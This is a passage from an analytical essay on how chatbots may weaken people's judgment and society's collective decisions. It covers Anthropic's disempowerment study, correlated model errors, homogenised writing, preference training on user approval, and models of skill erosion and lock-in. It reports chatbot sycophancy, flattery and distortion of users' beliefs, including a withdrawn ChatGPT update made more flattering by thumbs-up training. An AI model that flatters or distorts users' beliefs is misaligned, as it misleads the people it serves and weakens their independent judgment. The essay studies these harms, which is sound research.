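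The rates varied greatly by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (Anthropic's summary of the study shows about 9.5 per cent). The figure was about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which came up in about 40 per cent of all conversations. A chatbot that people use mostly for company could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it behaved the same way on each topic.

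To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on these three scales and four others, such as attachment and vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74 per cent of the time and was within one step 96 per cent of the time. This agreement is reasonable but not enough for counting something so rare. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1 per cent of those it read, as severe for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in every 200 conversations it read, about half of the severe cases would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations cannot detect such a low error rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the same problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

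Some errors would have lowered the count. In a separate test, the first model discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. The 0.076 per cent figure is best taken as a rough indication that severe cases were rare on one company's chatbot in one week.

### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the company keeps for longer. Their sample had 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. The share with signs of actualised reality distortion reached about 1 per cent in August and then partly fell back. People tend to rate conversations that went unusually well or badly,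 so these levels are not comparable with those from December.

The cause of the rise is unknown. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, whereas a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Personal topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. As the models made fewer basic mistakes, users had fewer to report, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. If this explains the whole rise, users were no worse off at the end of 2025 than a year earlier.

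A little evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that something did change in mid-2025. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from people who reported harm to themselves or to someone they knew. In most of the 86 accounts that gave a start date, the reported harm began between April and September 2025. About two thirds of all the accounts involved ChatGPT, so a change in who rates Claude's answers could not explain the pattern. But these people volunteered their stories, and news coverage may have influenced who came forward.

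The rates from December 2025 may also not apply to newer models. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in March and April 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 25 per cent of conversations in which people asked for guidance about relationships. Anthropic then trained its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, partly on difficult conversations of this kind. When the company tested the new model on real conversations in which earlier models had given in to the user, it was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. This result covers only sycophancy, which is one of several sources of disempowerment.

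### How many people

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076 per cent, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million conservative because ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. The estimate assumes that the chatbot behaves like Claude and that people use it for the same things, which is a large assumption because the rate varies so much by topic.

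Over a year, 76,000 conversations a day would add up to about 28 million. They would affect 28 million people if each involved a different person, but only 76,000 if the same people had one every day. The study cannot show which is closer to the truth because Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next.

Suppose that everyone who uses a chatbot has 500 conversations with it a year. If each conversation independently has a 0.076 per cent chance of being severe, a user's chance of having at least one severe conversation in the year is

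1 − (1 − 0.00076)^500 ≈ 0.32.

Nearly a third of users would have one. But the same total could also fall on a much smaller group:

| Who is at risk | Severe conversations a year for each person at risk | Share of all users with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.38 | 32% |
| One user in 10 | 3.8 | 10% |
| One user in 100 | 38 | 1% |

If everyone is at equal risk, most of those affected have a single severe conversation in a year, and many may soon forget it. If only one user in 100 is at risk, each of those users has a severe conversation about every ten days. The second situation is probably worse for the people affected, but it is less of a threat to society's ability to steer itself, unless those people hold unusually powerful positions.

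Serious cases seem to be concentrated among a small share of users. OpenAI reported that in a given week, 0.15 per cent of users and 0.03 per cent of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose the average user sent 25 messages a week. If the messages showing these signs were scattered at random among users, about 0.75 per cent of users would have sent one, five times the share OpenAI found. Instead, each affected user would have sent about five such messages on average. Among 800 million weekly users, 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million people. They could be largely the same people every week or a changing group, and some may have been just as lonely before they started using ChatGPT.

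Other studies found similar clustering. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* examined more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the signs of emotional involvement, while most of the users sampled had fairly neutral or practical conversations. In an extreme case, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chat histories of 19 people whose conversations had become delusional. Together they had 4,761 conversations containing about 391,000 messages, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. The study shows that a few people can generate thousands of conversations, but it cannot show how common such cases are because participants were chosen for their delusions.

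Mild cases are probably more widespread. Between one in 70 and one in 50 of the Claude conversations had mild potential for distortion, depending on the kind, as when a chatbot fails to correct a mistaken statistic. At a rate of one in 60, someone with 500 conversations a year would have about eight of these. Each might have almost no effect, but even very small effects can matter if they reach nearly everyone.

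### Small changes in many people

In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) distinguished the question of why a particular person falls ill from the question of why a population has as much illness as it does. If everyone is equally exposed to a cause, comparing sick people with healthy people will show only what makes some people more susceptible, not the cause itself. In a country where almost everyone uses chatbots, a comparison of distressed and contented users might find that isolated people are more likely to be distressed, but miss an increase in distress that chatbots had caused among all users.

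A small shift in a population's average can greatly change the number of people at the extremes. Suppose that loneliness follows a bell curve and becomes a serious problem at two standard deviations above the current average. About 2.3 per cent of people are beyond that point. If everyone becomes lonelier by 0.2 standard deviations, a change that few would notice in themselves, the share rises to 3.6 per cent. In a country with 50 million adults, that is about 660,000 more people. If chatbots instead had a small average benefit of the same size, the share would fall to 1.4 per cent.

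Trials that find no average effect are therefore less reassuring. Kirk and colleagues found no average effect of a chatbot's warmth on emotional health, with a margin of error of a twentieth of a standard deviation. A harmful shift of that size would still raise the share of people beyond the threshold from 2.3 to about 2.6 per cent.

Rose drew on a study of 52 places in 32 countries, where places with higher average blood pressure had more people with hypertension and those with higher average alcohol consumption had more heavy drinkers (Penman and Johnson, 2006, *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*). Penman and Johnson doubt that this pattern means whole populations move together over time, because Rose compared different countries rather than following one country for years. An average can rise because everyone changes a little or because a few people change a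 lot. In Mississippi, average body mass index and obesity both rose between 1990 and 2003, but the heaviest part of the population changed far more than the lightest.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, chatbot flattery had similar effects on people with different personalities, which suggests a shift across the whole population. But emotional attachment is concentrated among a small number of users, which suggests that most of the change is at the extreme. The best response depends on which is right. According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose argued that the many people at low risk may produce more cases of disease than the few at high risk, so changing everyone's risk can prevent more illness. He also warned that such measures expose everyone to side effects while offering each person little chance of benefit. Similarly, making every chatbot colder might protect some users from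 becoming dependent, but it would also take that warmth away from people it helps.

### The fallacy of composition

Inferring that a society will lose its influence because individual users were harmed can involve the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of the parts must be true of the whole. One person at a football match can see better by standing up, but if everyone stands up, hardly anyone sees better. Whether such an inference works depends on how the parts combine. It sometimes does, since a wall made entirely of red bricks is red.

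Harm to individuals can add up. If chatbots ruin the marriages of a thousand couples, the total damage is roughly a thousand times the damage to one couple. Influence over shared decisions does not add up this way. Suppose a committee of nine people decides by majority vote. If one member follows a chatbot's advice on everything, the other eight can still outvote that member. If five members follow the same chatbot, its advice decides every vote, whatever the members would have wanted.

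A problem can harm many people without causing a loss of collective influence. Smoking kills millions of people every year, but it has not stopped governments from responding to the public. When enough people wanted protection from tobacco, many governments taxed it, restricted its advertising and banned smoking indoors.

The harms that Sharma and colleagues describe are mostly private. In the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the distortion most often concerned what other people in the user's life were thinking or feeling. Someone who wrongly concludes that their husband is a narcissist may end a good marriage, but this has no obvious effect on public decisions such as tax policy. If 76,000 conversations a day had consequences like this, the result would be a serious public health problem, but not by itself a structural loss of influence.

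Even if there are few severe cases, a society-wide loss of human influence could still happen, because mild effects could matter more than severe ones. Chatbots that slightly changed how tens of millions of people judged a political question could swing a close election if they pushed most of those people in the same direction.

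## When many people use the same few models

Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, and chatbots change the votes of 20,000 of them. If each of these voters is equally likely to switch in either direction, most of the switches cancel out, and the typical net change is the square root of 20,000, or about 140 votes. If they all switch the same way, the net change is 20,000 votes. Even if only 51 per cent of them switch to "yes" and 49 per cent switch to "no", "yes" gains a net 400 votes, nearly three times the typical random change.

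The tilt matters more as the number of voters and switchers grows. With a hundred times as many of each, the typical random change grows only tenfold, to about 1,400 votes, while the gain from the tilt grows a hundredfold, to 40,000. A chatbot that sways many people in all directions may therefore change the vote less than one that sways a few people in the same direction.

### Counting independent judgments

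Errors about facts cancel out in a similar way. If a thousand people estimate the cost of a new bridge, some will guess too high and others too low, and the average will usually be closer than most of the individual guesses. But if they have all read the same misleading article, their errors will lean the same way, and averaging won't remove the part they share. The correlation *r* measures this. It is 0 when one person's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 when the errors rise and fall together. If *n* people make errors of similar size, with an average correlation of *r*, their average is as reliable as the average of

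n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

people whose errors are independent. A thousand people with a correlation of 0.1 are worth only about ten independent people. Asking more people barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, however large the crowd.

People's errors were correlated long before chatbots, because people read the same newspapers and learned from the same teachers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. The effect of chatbots depends on how much they add to this. An increase from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut the value of a large crowd from that of ten independent people to that of five.

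The eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem applies the same idea to voting. If each voter is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and the voters' errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all follow a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time, each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time.

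A committee of nine such voters would reach the right answer about 73 per cent of the time without the chatbot, so following it would help them. The same advice can therefore improve a small committee's decisions while making a large electorate's worse. Experiments that score people one at a time, like Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, can't detect the electorate's loss. The theorem also implies that if voters are usually wrong about something, the majority in a large electorate of independent voters is almost certain to be wrong. A shared adviser with a better record would then be an improvement.

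### Models that make the same mistakes

If different companies' models made different mistakes, competition between them would preserve some independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked this with multiple-choice tests. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

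Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people taking these tests would probably also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. It is more telling that accurate models made more similar mistakes than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but checking one chatbot against another may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

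Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Every firm was filling the same job, so some of these people may have been unsuited to it. But an applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to get an interview elsewhere if the other models make the same mistakes.

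Spiro tested forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were made by three different companies. Each model gave probabilities for 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus, all of which had outcomes that were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

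This figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer close to 50 per cent will both be much too low when an event happens and much too high when it doesn't, so their errors will be strongly correlated even if they have nothing else in common.

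Shared errors in models affect society only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of models influencing people in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers over the following months, but largely because both were close to the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed one. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than any of the models and had little reason to defer to them, so ordinary users asking about an unfamiliar subject might behave very differently.

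### Writing and ideas

The best-known early evidence that AI makes people's work more alike comes from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which some people wrote short stories with ideas from a language model and others without. Frigerio and colleagues report that the AI ideas improved readers' ratings of the stories, especially those by less creative writers, but made the stories more similar to one another.

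Studies like this often measure similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent texts. Texts with similar meanings usually have similar lists. The researchers compare two lists using cosine similarity, a score that equals 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. On this measure, stories by people who had seen one AI idea were 0.56 standard deviations more similar to the rest of their group than unaided stories were. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, repeated the comparison on the 293 stories with three other embedding models and got effects of 0.29 to 0.50, so the effect is moderate and fairly robust. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises experiments with similar results for argumentative essays and for brainstorming, where people using a model felt more productive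 while their ideas converged.

The models' own answers are also quite alike. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models gave exactly the same one.

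These numbers are higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of answers to unrelated requests partly because any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent exceeded 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used for strong similarity. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for shared subject and format.

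Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the most famous example, a request for a metaphor about time. Of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the instructions made the answers more varied. Neither paper collected answers from people, who might also often compare time to a river. Kim and colleagues cite a study that did compare models with people (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), which found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

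Users can reject or rewrite what a model gives them. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) therefore looked at finished work rather than raw model output, using 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on the data science site Kaggle between 2019 and 2026. Many of these programs contain a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes results repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT came out to 92 per cent by May 2026.

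Other routine parts of the code, such as variable names and commands for loading data, also became more alike. The contestants' approaches to the problems did not become significantly more alike over time. Burtch suggests that programmers choose their own methods but leave the details to the AI, so only the details converge. But contestants have a strong incentive to find a method that others have missed, and people without that incentive may leave the method to the AI as well. Approaches were slightly more alike in contests with more signs of AI use, which hints that some contestants were already doing this.

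Evidence from everyday writing is less certain. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left the main content unchanged. However, similarity scores can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Liu and Shu re-examined an earlier study by Liu, which had found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT's release. The similarity score rose with comment length, whatever the content, and length alone reproduced 81 per cent of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. On two technical question-and-answer sites, an apparent convergence after ChatGPT also disappeared once they accounted for length. They could not confirm that any of 12 earlier studies of changes over time had corrected for length.

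When writing styles converge, the content of public debate can change too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research in which AI assistance moved people from other cultures towards Western ways of writing. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which a writing assistant that favoured one opinion changed the views people expressed in their texts. If millions of people used the same assistant to write to their representatives, a small bias would push all their letters in the same direction.

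### Research topics

Scientists are among the heaviest users of AI, and their publications are a long record of what they chose to study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not. But samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than samples of other papers, and AI use was associated with 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

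Most of that AI was older machine learning rather than chatbots. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clustered in areas with plenty of data, which suggests a cause other than researchers taking the same advice. The AI papers also made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, too few to narrow science as a whole by much unless they draw people away from other topics.

More recent studies do not show chatbots narrowing research. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It shrank in computer science, but the decline had begun years before ChatGPT as researchers moved into fields such as deep learning. In biology and medicine, most of the apparent sharp narrowing after 2022 came from journals standardising their formats,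 and it disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) even found that research had broadened somewhat. An index of how widely scientists spread their papers across fields rose from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.71 in 2025, and publications in major fields became less concentrated in a few topics. Neither study isolates the effect of chatbots, so chatbots could have narrowed research while something else broadened it, but any narrowing has been too small to reverse the overall trend.

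### Flattery and division

A sycophantic chatbot can have the opposite effect, because it agrees with people who disagree with one another. Suppose a street is evenly divided over a new cycle lane, and everyone asks the same flattering chatbot about it. Supporters and opponents both become more convinced, so the two sides move further apart even though the average opinion stays the same. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures this kind of change by the gap between the decisions of people who initially leaned one way and those who leaned the other. Flattery would widen the gap, while giving everyone the same advice would narrow it.

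Personalisation makes flattery easier. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) measured models' openness to a user's opinion in a debate. Models with information about the user averaged 70 per cent on this measure, while one model given neutral text instead scored between 46 and 50 per cent. A few demographic facts alone produced much of the increase. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that personalised chatbots could form an echo chamber around each user, in which the model moves towards the user's opinion and becomes more persuasive.

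The effects of flattery do not always cancel out across a population. If 70 per cent of people share a misconception, a chatbot that agrees with everyone will strengthen it in most of the population. Flattery can also shift people's attitudes in the same direction even when their opinions remain varied. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants had quarrels over different things with different people, but those who were flattered tended to become surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. If that happened to millions of people, compromise would become harder for all sides in a dispute.

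Burtch's explanation suggests when each tendency will dominate. People with no opinion about something tend to take what the chatbot offers, so their choices converge. This is likely for routine code, polite phrasing and facts outside their experience. People with strong opinions, as in quarrels and heated political questions, are more likely to drift apart because a sycophantic chatbot will agree with each of them. Obscure political questions may be more open to a common influence, because few voters know enough about a minor tax or a local judge to have an opinion for the chatbot to repeat.

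The effect also depends on who else people talk to. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations in which a neutral model influenced groups of like-minded people more than mixed groups, because it gave the like-minded groups a perspective they lacked. The same chatbot could therefore make opinions more varied in a like-minded group but more alike in a mixed one.

Competition between providers helps only to the extent that their models differ. If the errors of different companies' models had a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of companies would be no more useful than two independent advisers. Personalisation could add variety in tone and opinion, but each user's version would still come from the same model and could make the same factual errors. People would then disagree more about what they want while sharing the same mistaken beliefs. Users have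 some reason to seek variety, because work that looks like everyone else's is often less valuable.

### One assistant trained on everyone's approval

Training a chatbot on users' approval can let the preferences of some users affect the answers everyone gets. Suppose a developer shows 100 people a plain answer and a flattering one. Eighty have no preference and split evenly, while the other 20 choose the flattering answer. The flattering answer wins 60 to 40, so a preference model trained on these choices will give it the higher score. If the developer then trains the chatbot to produce whatever scores highest, everyone gets flattery, although only a fifth of the people preferred it.

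A preference model can avoid this if it learns who wants which answer, but current models handle disagreement poorly. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of chatbot answers, with 25 people judging each example. Preference models matched these judgments less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Training on human feedback may also reduce variety. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which models produced less varied output after such training.

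The ratings of Claude that Sharma and colleagues analysed suggest which preferences might spread in this way. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the overall 79.8 per cent. This held whether the potential distortion concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions, and the pattern was similar across topics.

This does not prove that users prefer to be disempowered. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less disempowering one. Someone in distress may be grateful for any reply. Timing could also explain up to about four percentage points of the difference. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from about 76 per cent in October 2024 to about 84 per cent a year later. Disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, so conversations with that potential came disproportionately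 from months when users rated all conversations more generously.

Sharma and colleagues also found that mental health conversations had more disempowerment potential in months when they made up a larger share of the ratings, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. Over the 14 months, disempowerment potential and the share of conversations about mental health both rose, while the share about software fell. Trends like these produce strong correlations even when neither causes the other, so the mental health pattern might appear whether or not people sought out disempowering conversations.

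When Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's ordinary preference model, it did not reliably penalise disempowering answers. In one prompt, a user who had a report due and had not eaten by 1 p.m. asked Claude to decide what to do next. The preference model gave a score of 0.84 to an answer that ordered the user to stop and eat, and −0.14 to one that gave the same advice but left the choice to the user.

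The first answer would serve many people in that position better, so a high score for an answer labelled disempowering is not always a mistake. The model that applied these labels also sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference between them. Because the prompts were artificial, the test cannot measure how often the preference model would favour harmful deference in ordinary use. Still, it shows that general training for honesty and harmlessness may not be enough to counter a bias in user ratings if a developer adds those ratings to the reward.

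OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings from users to train the ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025, and it believes they contributed to the update's flattery. The people who clicked thumbs-up were rating their own conversations, but their clicks helped produce a more flattering assistant for many others who had never rated an answer.

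## Feedback between relying on AI and losing skill

A lawyer who drafts contracts with a chatbot gets less practice at drafting. If her own drafting gets worse, she has more reason to use the chatbot, and gets even less practice. This reinforcing feedback could continue until she can barely draft a contract. It could also stop early, for instance if clients get tired of contracts that all read alike. The trials were too short to show which will happen, so researchers have built mathematical models.

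In Oberman's model of one adviser and one user, reliance settles at the same level wherever it starts. Some newer models of whole populations have two stable levels of reliance, one low and one high, and which one a population reaches depends on where it starts. This makes lock-in possible, because a temporary change can move a population from the low level to the high one, where it stays after the change ends.

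### Lost skill against crowding

Frigerio and colleagues model a large group of people who all do the same kind of task, such as writing reports. At any moment, each person works either unaided or with AI. Someone working unaided earns

b_h × s,

where s is their unaided skill and b_h is the value of an expert's unaided work. Skill runs from a minimum, η, up to 1 for an expert. Someone using AI earns

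b_a − c × x,

where b_a is the benefit of AI-assisted work, x is the share of people who use AI, and c is the crowding cost. Similar tools tend to produce similar work, so AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive, and less valuable, as more people use AI. AI users all earn the same, whatever their own skill.

Skill depends on practice. While people work unaided, their skill rises towards 1. While they use AI, it falls towards η, the skill that someone keeps after relying on AI for a very long time. If η is 0.7, long-term users keep 70 per cent of an expert's skill, and if η is 0, they lose all of it. (Oberman used the same letter for something else.)

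Every so often, each person compares their earnings with those of someone chosen at random. The more the other person earns, the more likely the first is to copy their way of working, without considering whether it would suit them. Someone who has not written unaided for years may therefore copy a skilled unaided writer and do badly. A few people also switch at random, at a rate m, perhaps out of curiosity.

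Whether reliance feeds on itself depends on how the spread of AI changes the difference in earnings. Suppose that a share x of people use AI and that everyone's skill has had time to adjust. The average skill is then 1 − (1 − η)x. In the simplest version of the model, unaided workers have this average skill, so an AI user earns more than an unaided worker by

(b_a − cx) − b_h(1 − (1 − η)x) = b_a − b_h + (b_h(1 − η) − c)x.

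The balance term, b_h(1 − η) − c, determines whether AI becomes more or less attractive as it spreads. Here, b_h(1 − η) is the value of the skill that an expert would lose through long-term reliance, and c is the value that AI-assisted work loses when everyone uses AI. If the lost skill is worth more than c, each new user gives others more reason to use AI. If c is larger, each new user makes AI less attractive to others, and this limiting feedback leads the population to settle at a single level of use.

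Random switching makes two stable states harder to sustain, because it keeps moving people out of whichever group is larger. Frigerio and colleagues prove that two stable states are possible only if the balance term exceeds 8m.

In their main example, an expert's work is worth 1, long-term users lose all their skill (η = 0), and m is 0.002. With a crowding cost of 0.25, the balance term is 0.75, far above the required 0.016. The outcome then depends on the benefit of AI:

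| Benefit of AI-assisted work (b_a) | Where the population settles |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.325 | Almost everyone works unaided |
| About 0.325 to 0.925 | Either, depending on history |
| Above about 0.925 | Almost everyone uses AI |

Suppose AI starts out poor and slowly improves. Hardly anyone uses it until its benefit reaches about 0.925, and then almost everyone switches. If the benefit later falls, perhaps because prices rise, almost everyone keeps using AI until the benefit drops to about 0.325.

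Populations in the middle range can get stuck in the worse of the two states. At an AI benefit of 0.6, people in the unaided population are nearly all experts and earn close to 1. People in the reliant population earn only about 0.35, because crowding reduces the benefit by 0.25. But anyone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and at first earns even less.

A higher crowding cost narrows the middle range. Above a crowding cost of 0.984 (1 minus the required 0.016), only one stable state remains at any level of AI benefit. This limit applies when every new user adds the same amount of crowding. If the crowding cost stays small until AI is common and then rises steeply, a population can still have two stable states above that limit, one with almost no AI use and one with partial use.

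### When people stick to their habits

Unaided workers are probably more skilled than the average person. Someone who has worked unaided for years will still be an expert, even if everyone around them has lost their skill. When Frigerio and colleagues tracked each person's skill separately in simulations of 4,000 people, the range with two stable states shrank considerably. It ran only from about 0.79 to 0.96 when skills adapted about as fast as people changed their way of working.

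The size of this correction depends on the ratio ρ, the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people switch between AI and unaided work. The balance term becomes

b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c.

If ρ is 1, lost skill counts half as much as before. In the main example, the two stable states disappear once ρ exceeds about 2.8. If an unused skill halves in three months and people's choices typically last about a year, ρ is about 2.8, so realistic habits might be just enough to prevent lock-in.

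However, the same persistence divides the population by skill. At a ρ of 1, unaided workers are on average more skilled than AI users by half the full range, and at higher values most people end up either highly skilled or almost unskilled. A profession is more prone to collective lock-in if people often switch between using AI and working unaided, and more likely to split into experts and dependants if they keep to their habits.

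Making AI output more varied could also have the unwelcome effect of making it harder for people to stop using AI. Varied output reduces crowding, which makes AI-assisted work more valuable but also lets AI use spread further. In one example, Frigerio and colleagues reduced the crowding cost from 0.25 to 0.10. The benefit at which people took up AI barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.95, but the benefit at which they gave it up fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

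### Returning to unaided work

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses nearly the same model to explain why giving up AI is harder than adopting it. An expert's unaided work is again worth 1, and long-term AI users lose all their skill. He first removes crowding and random switching from the model, then asks whether one person who chooses differently from everyone else can lead others to switch too.

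In a population of experts, a lone AI user earns the benefit of AI, b, while everyone else earns 1. Others tend to adopt AI only if b is greater than 1. Nobody has lost any skill yet, so skill loss has no effect on this threshold.

In a population where everyone relies on AI, someone who gives it up, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, starts with no skill and earns almost nothing. The holdout's skill grows with practice, but they may go back to AI before it has grown enough to win anyone over. Each person they win over also starts with no skill. Unaided work spreads only if the average holdout converts more than one AI user before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than the benefit of AI.

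In his main example, experts adopt AI only if its benefit exceeds 1, but a population that relies on it gives it up only if the benefit falls below 0.32. Simulations with 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users support the lower threshold. The holdouts' chance of making unaided work the majority again fell to zero as the benefit rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

The threshold for returning depends on how quickly people relearn. When Lambiotte doubled the speed of relearning, the threshold rose from 0.32 to 0.49, so the benefit of AI had to fall much less before people returned. How quickly people lost skill did not affect the threshold, because everyone in the reliant population had already lost all their skill. A profession could therefore lose a skill quickly and still recover if people could relearn it quickly.

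A mixed population tips into reliance more easily when skills erode faster. At an AI benefit of 0.6, the tipping point was 71 per cent of people using AI when skills eroded slowly and 48 per cent when they eroded four times as fast. Tools that keep users in practice therefore make it harder for a population to become reliant, while refresher training makes it easier for a reliant population to stop relying on AI.

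A temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, can also cause lock-in. To test this, Lambiotte restored a little random switching, so that there were always a few AI users to copy. He started with a population that mostly worked unaided at an AI benefit of 0.6, then temporarily raised the benefit to 1.2. Assuming that people reconsider their use of AI about once a week and that skills adapt over about five weeks, a 15-week advantage had no lasting effect in any of 20 simulations. A 16-week advantage left 30 per cent of the populations reliant on AI, and a 17-week advantage left all of them reliant. They were still reliant when the simulations ended, nearly eight years later.

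The four-month figure depends on the assumed pace. If people reconsidered only every three months, and their skills changed proportionally more slowly, the advantage would have to last about four years. It would also have to last longer if skills eroded more slowly than people relearned them. A month of free access would be unlikely to lock a profession into relying on AI if its skills fade over years.

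Average skill does not reliably predict whether a population will end up relying on AI. Lambiotte compared populations in which 70 per cent of people used AI and the average skill was 0.6. Populations in which unaided workers held much of the skill returned to unaided work, while those in which AI users held most of it came to rely on AI completely. A unit of skill contributed about three times as much to a return to unaided work when it was held by an unaided worker rather than an AI user. AI users' skill was declining and did not show in their results, so it gave others no reason to copy unaided work.

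### Knowledge as a by-product

A lawyer who works out how to word an unusual clause may explain it to a colleague or publish a note that other lawyers use. If she asks a chatbot instead, the rest of the profession may not gain that knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to this shared knowledge as AI improves.

In their model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case. People acquire both through the same effort. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs their own system and may also post an explanation that helps many others. But they do the work to fix their own system, and the explanation brings them little reward.

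AI gives people advice about their own case, so they make less effort and produce less general knowledge. With less general knowledge, they have less reason to make an effort at all, because knowledge about a particular case is only useful in combination with general knowledge. For example, a doctor who knows little about diseases gains little from examining a patient carefully.

General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases appear and software changes. If X measures how precise it is now, its precision in the next period, X′, follows from

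1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ².

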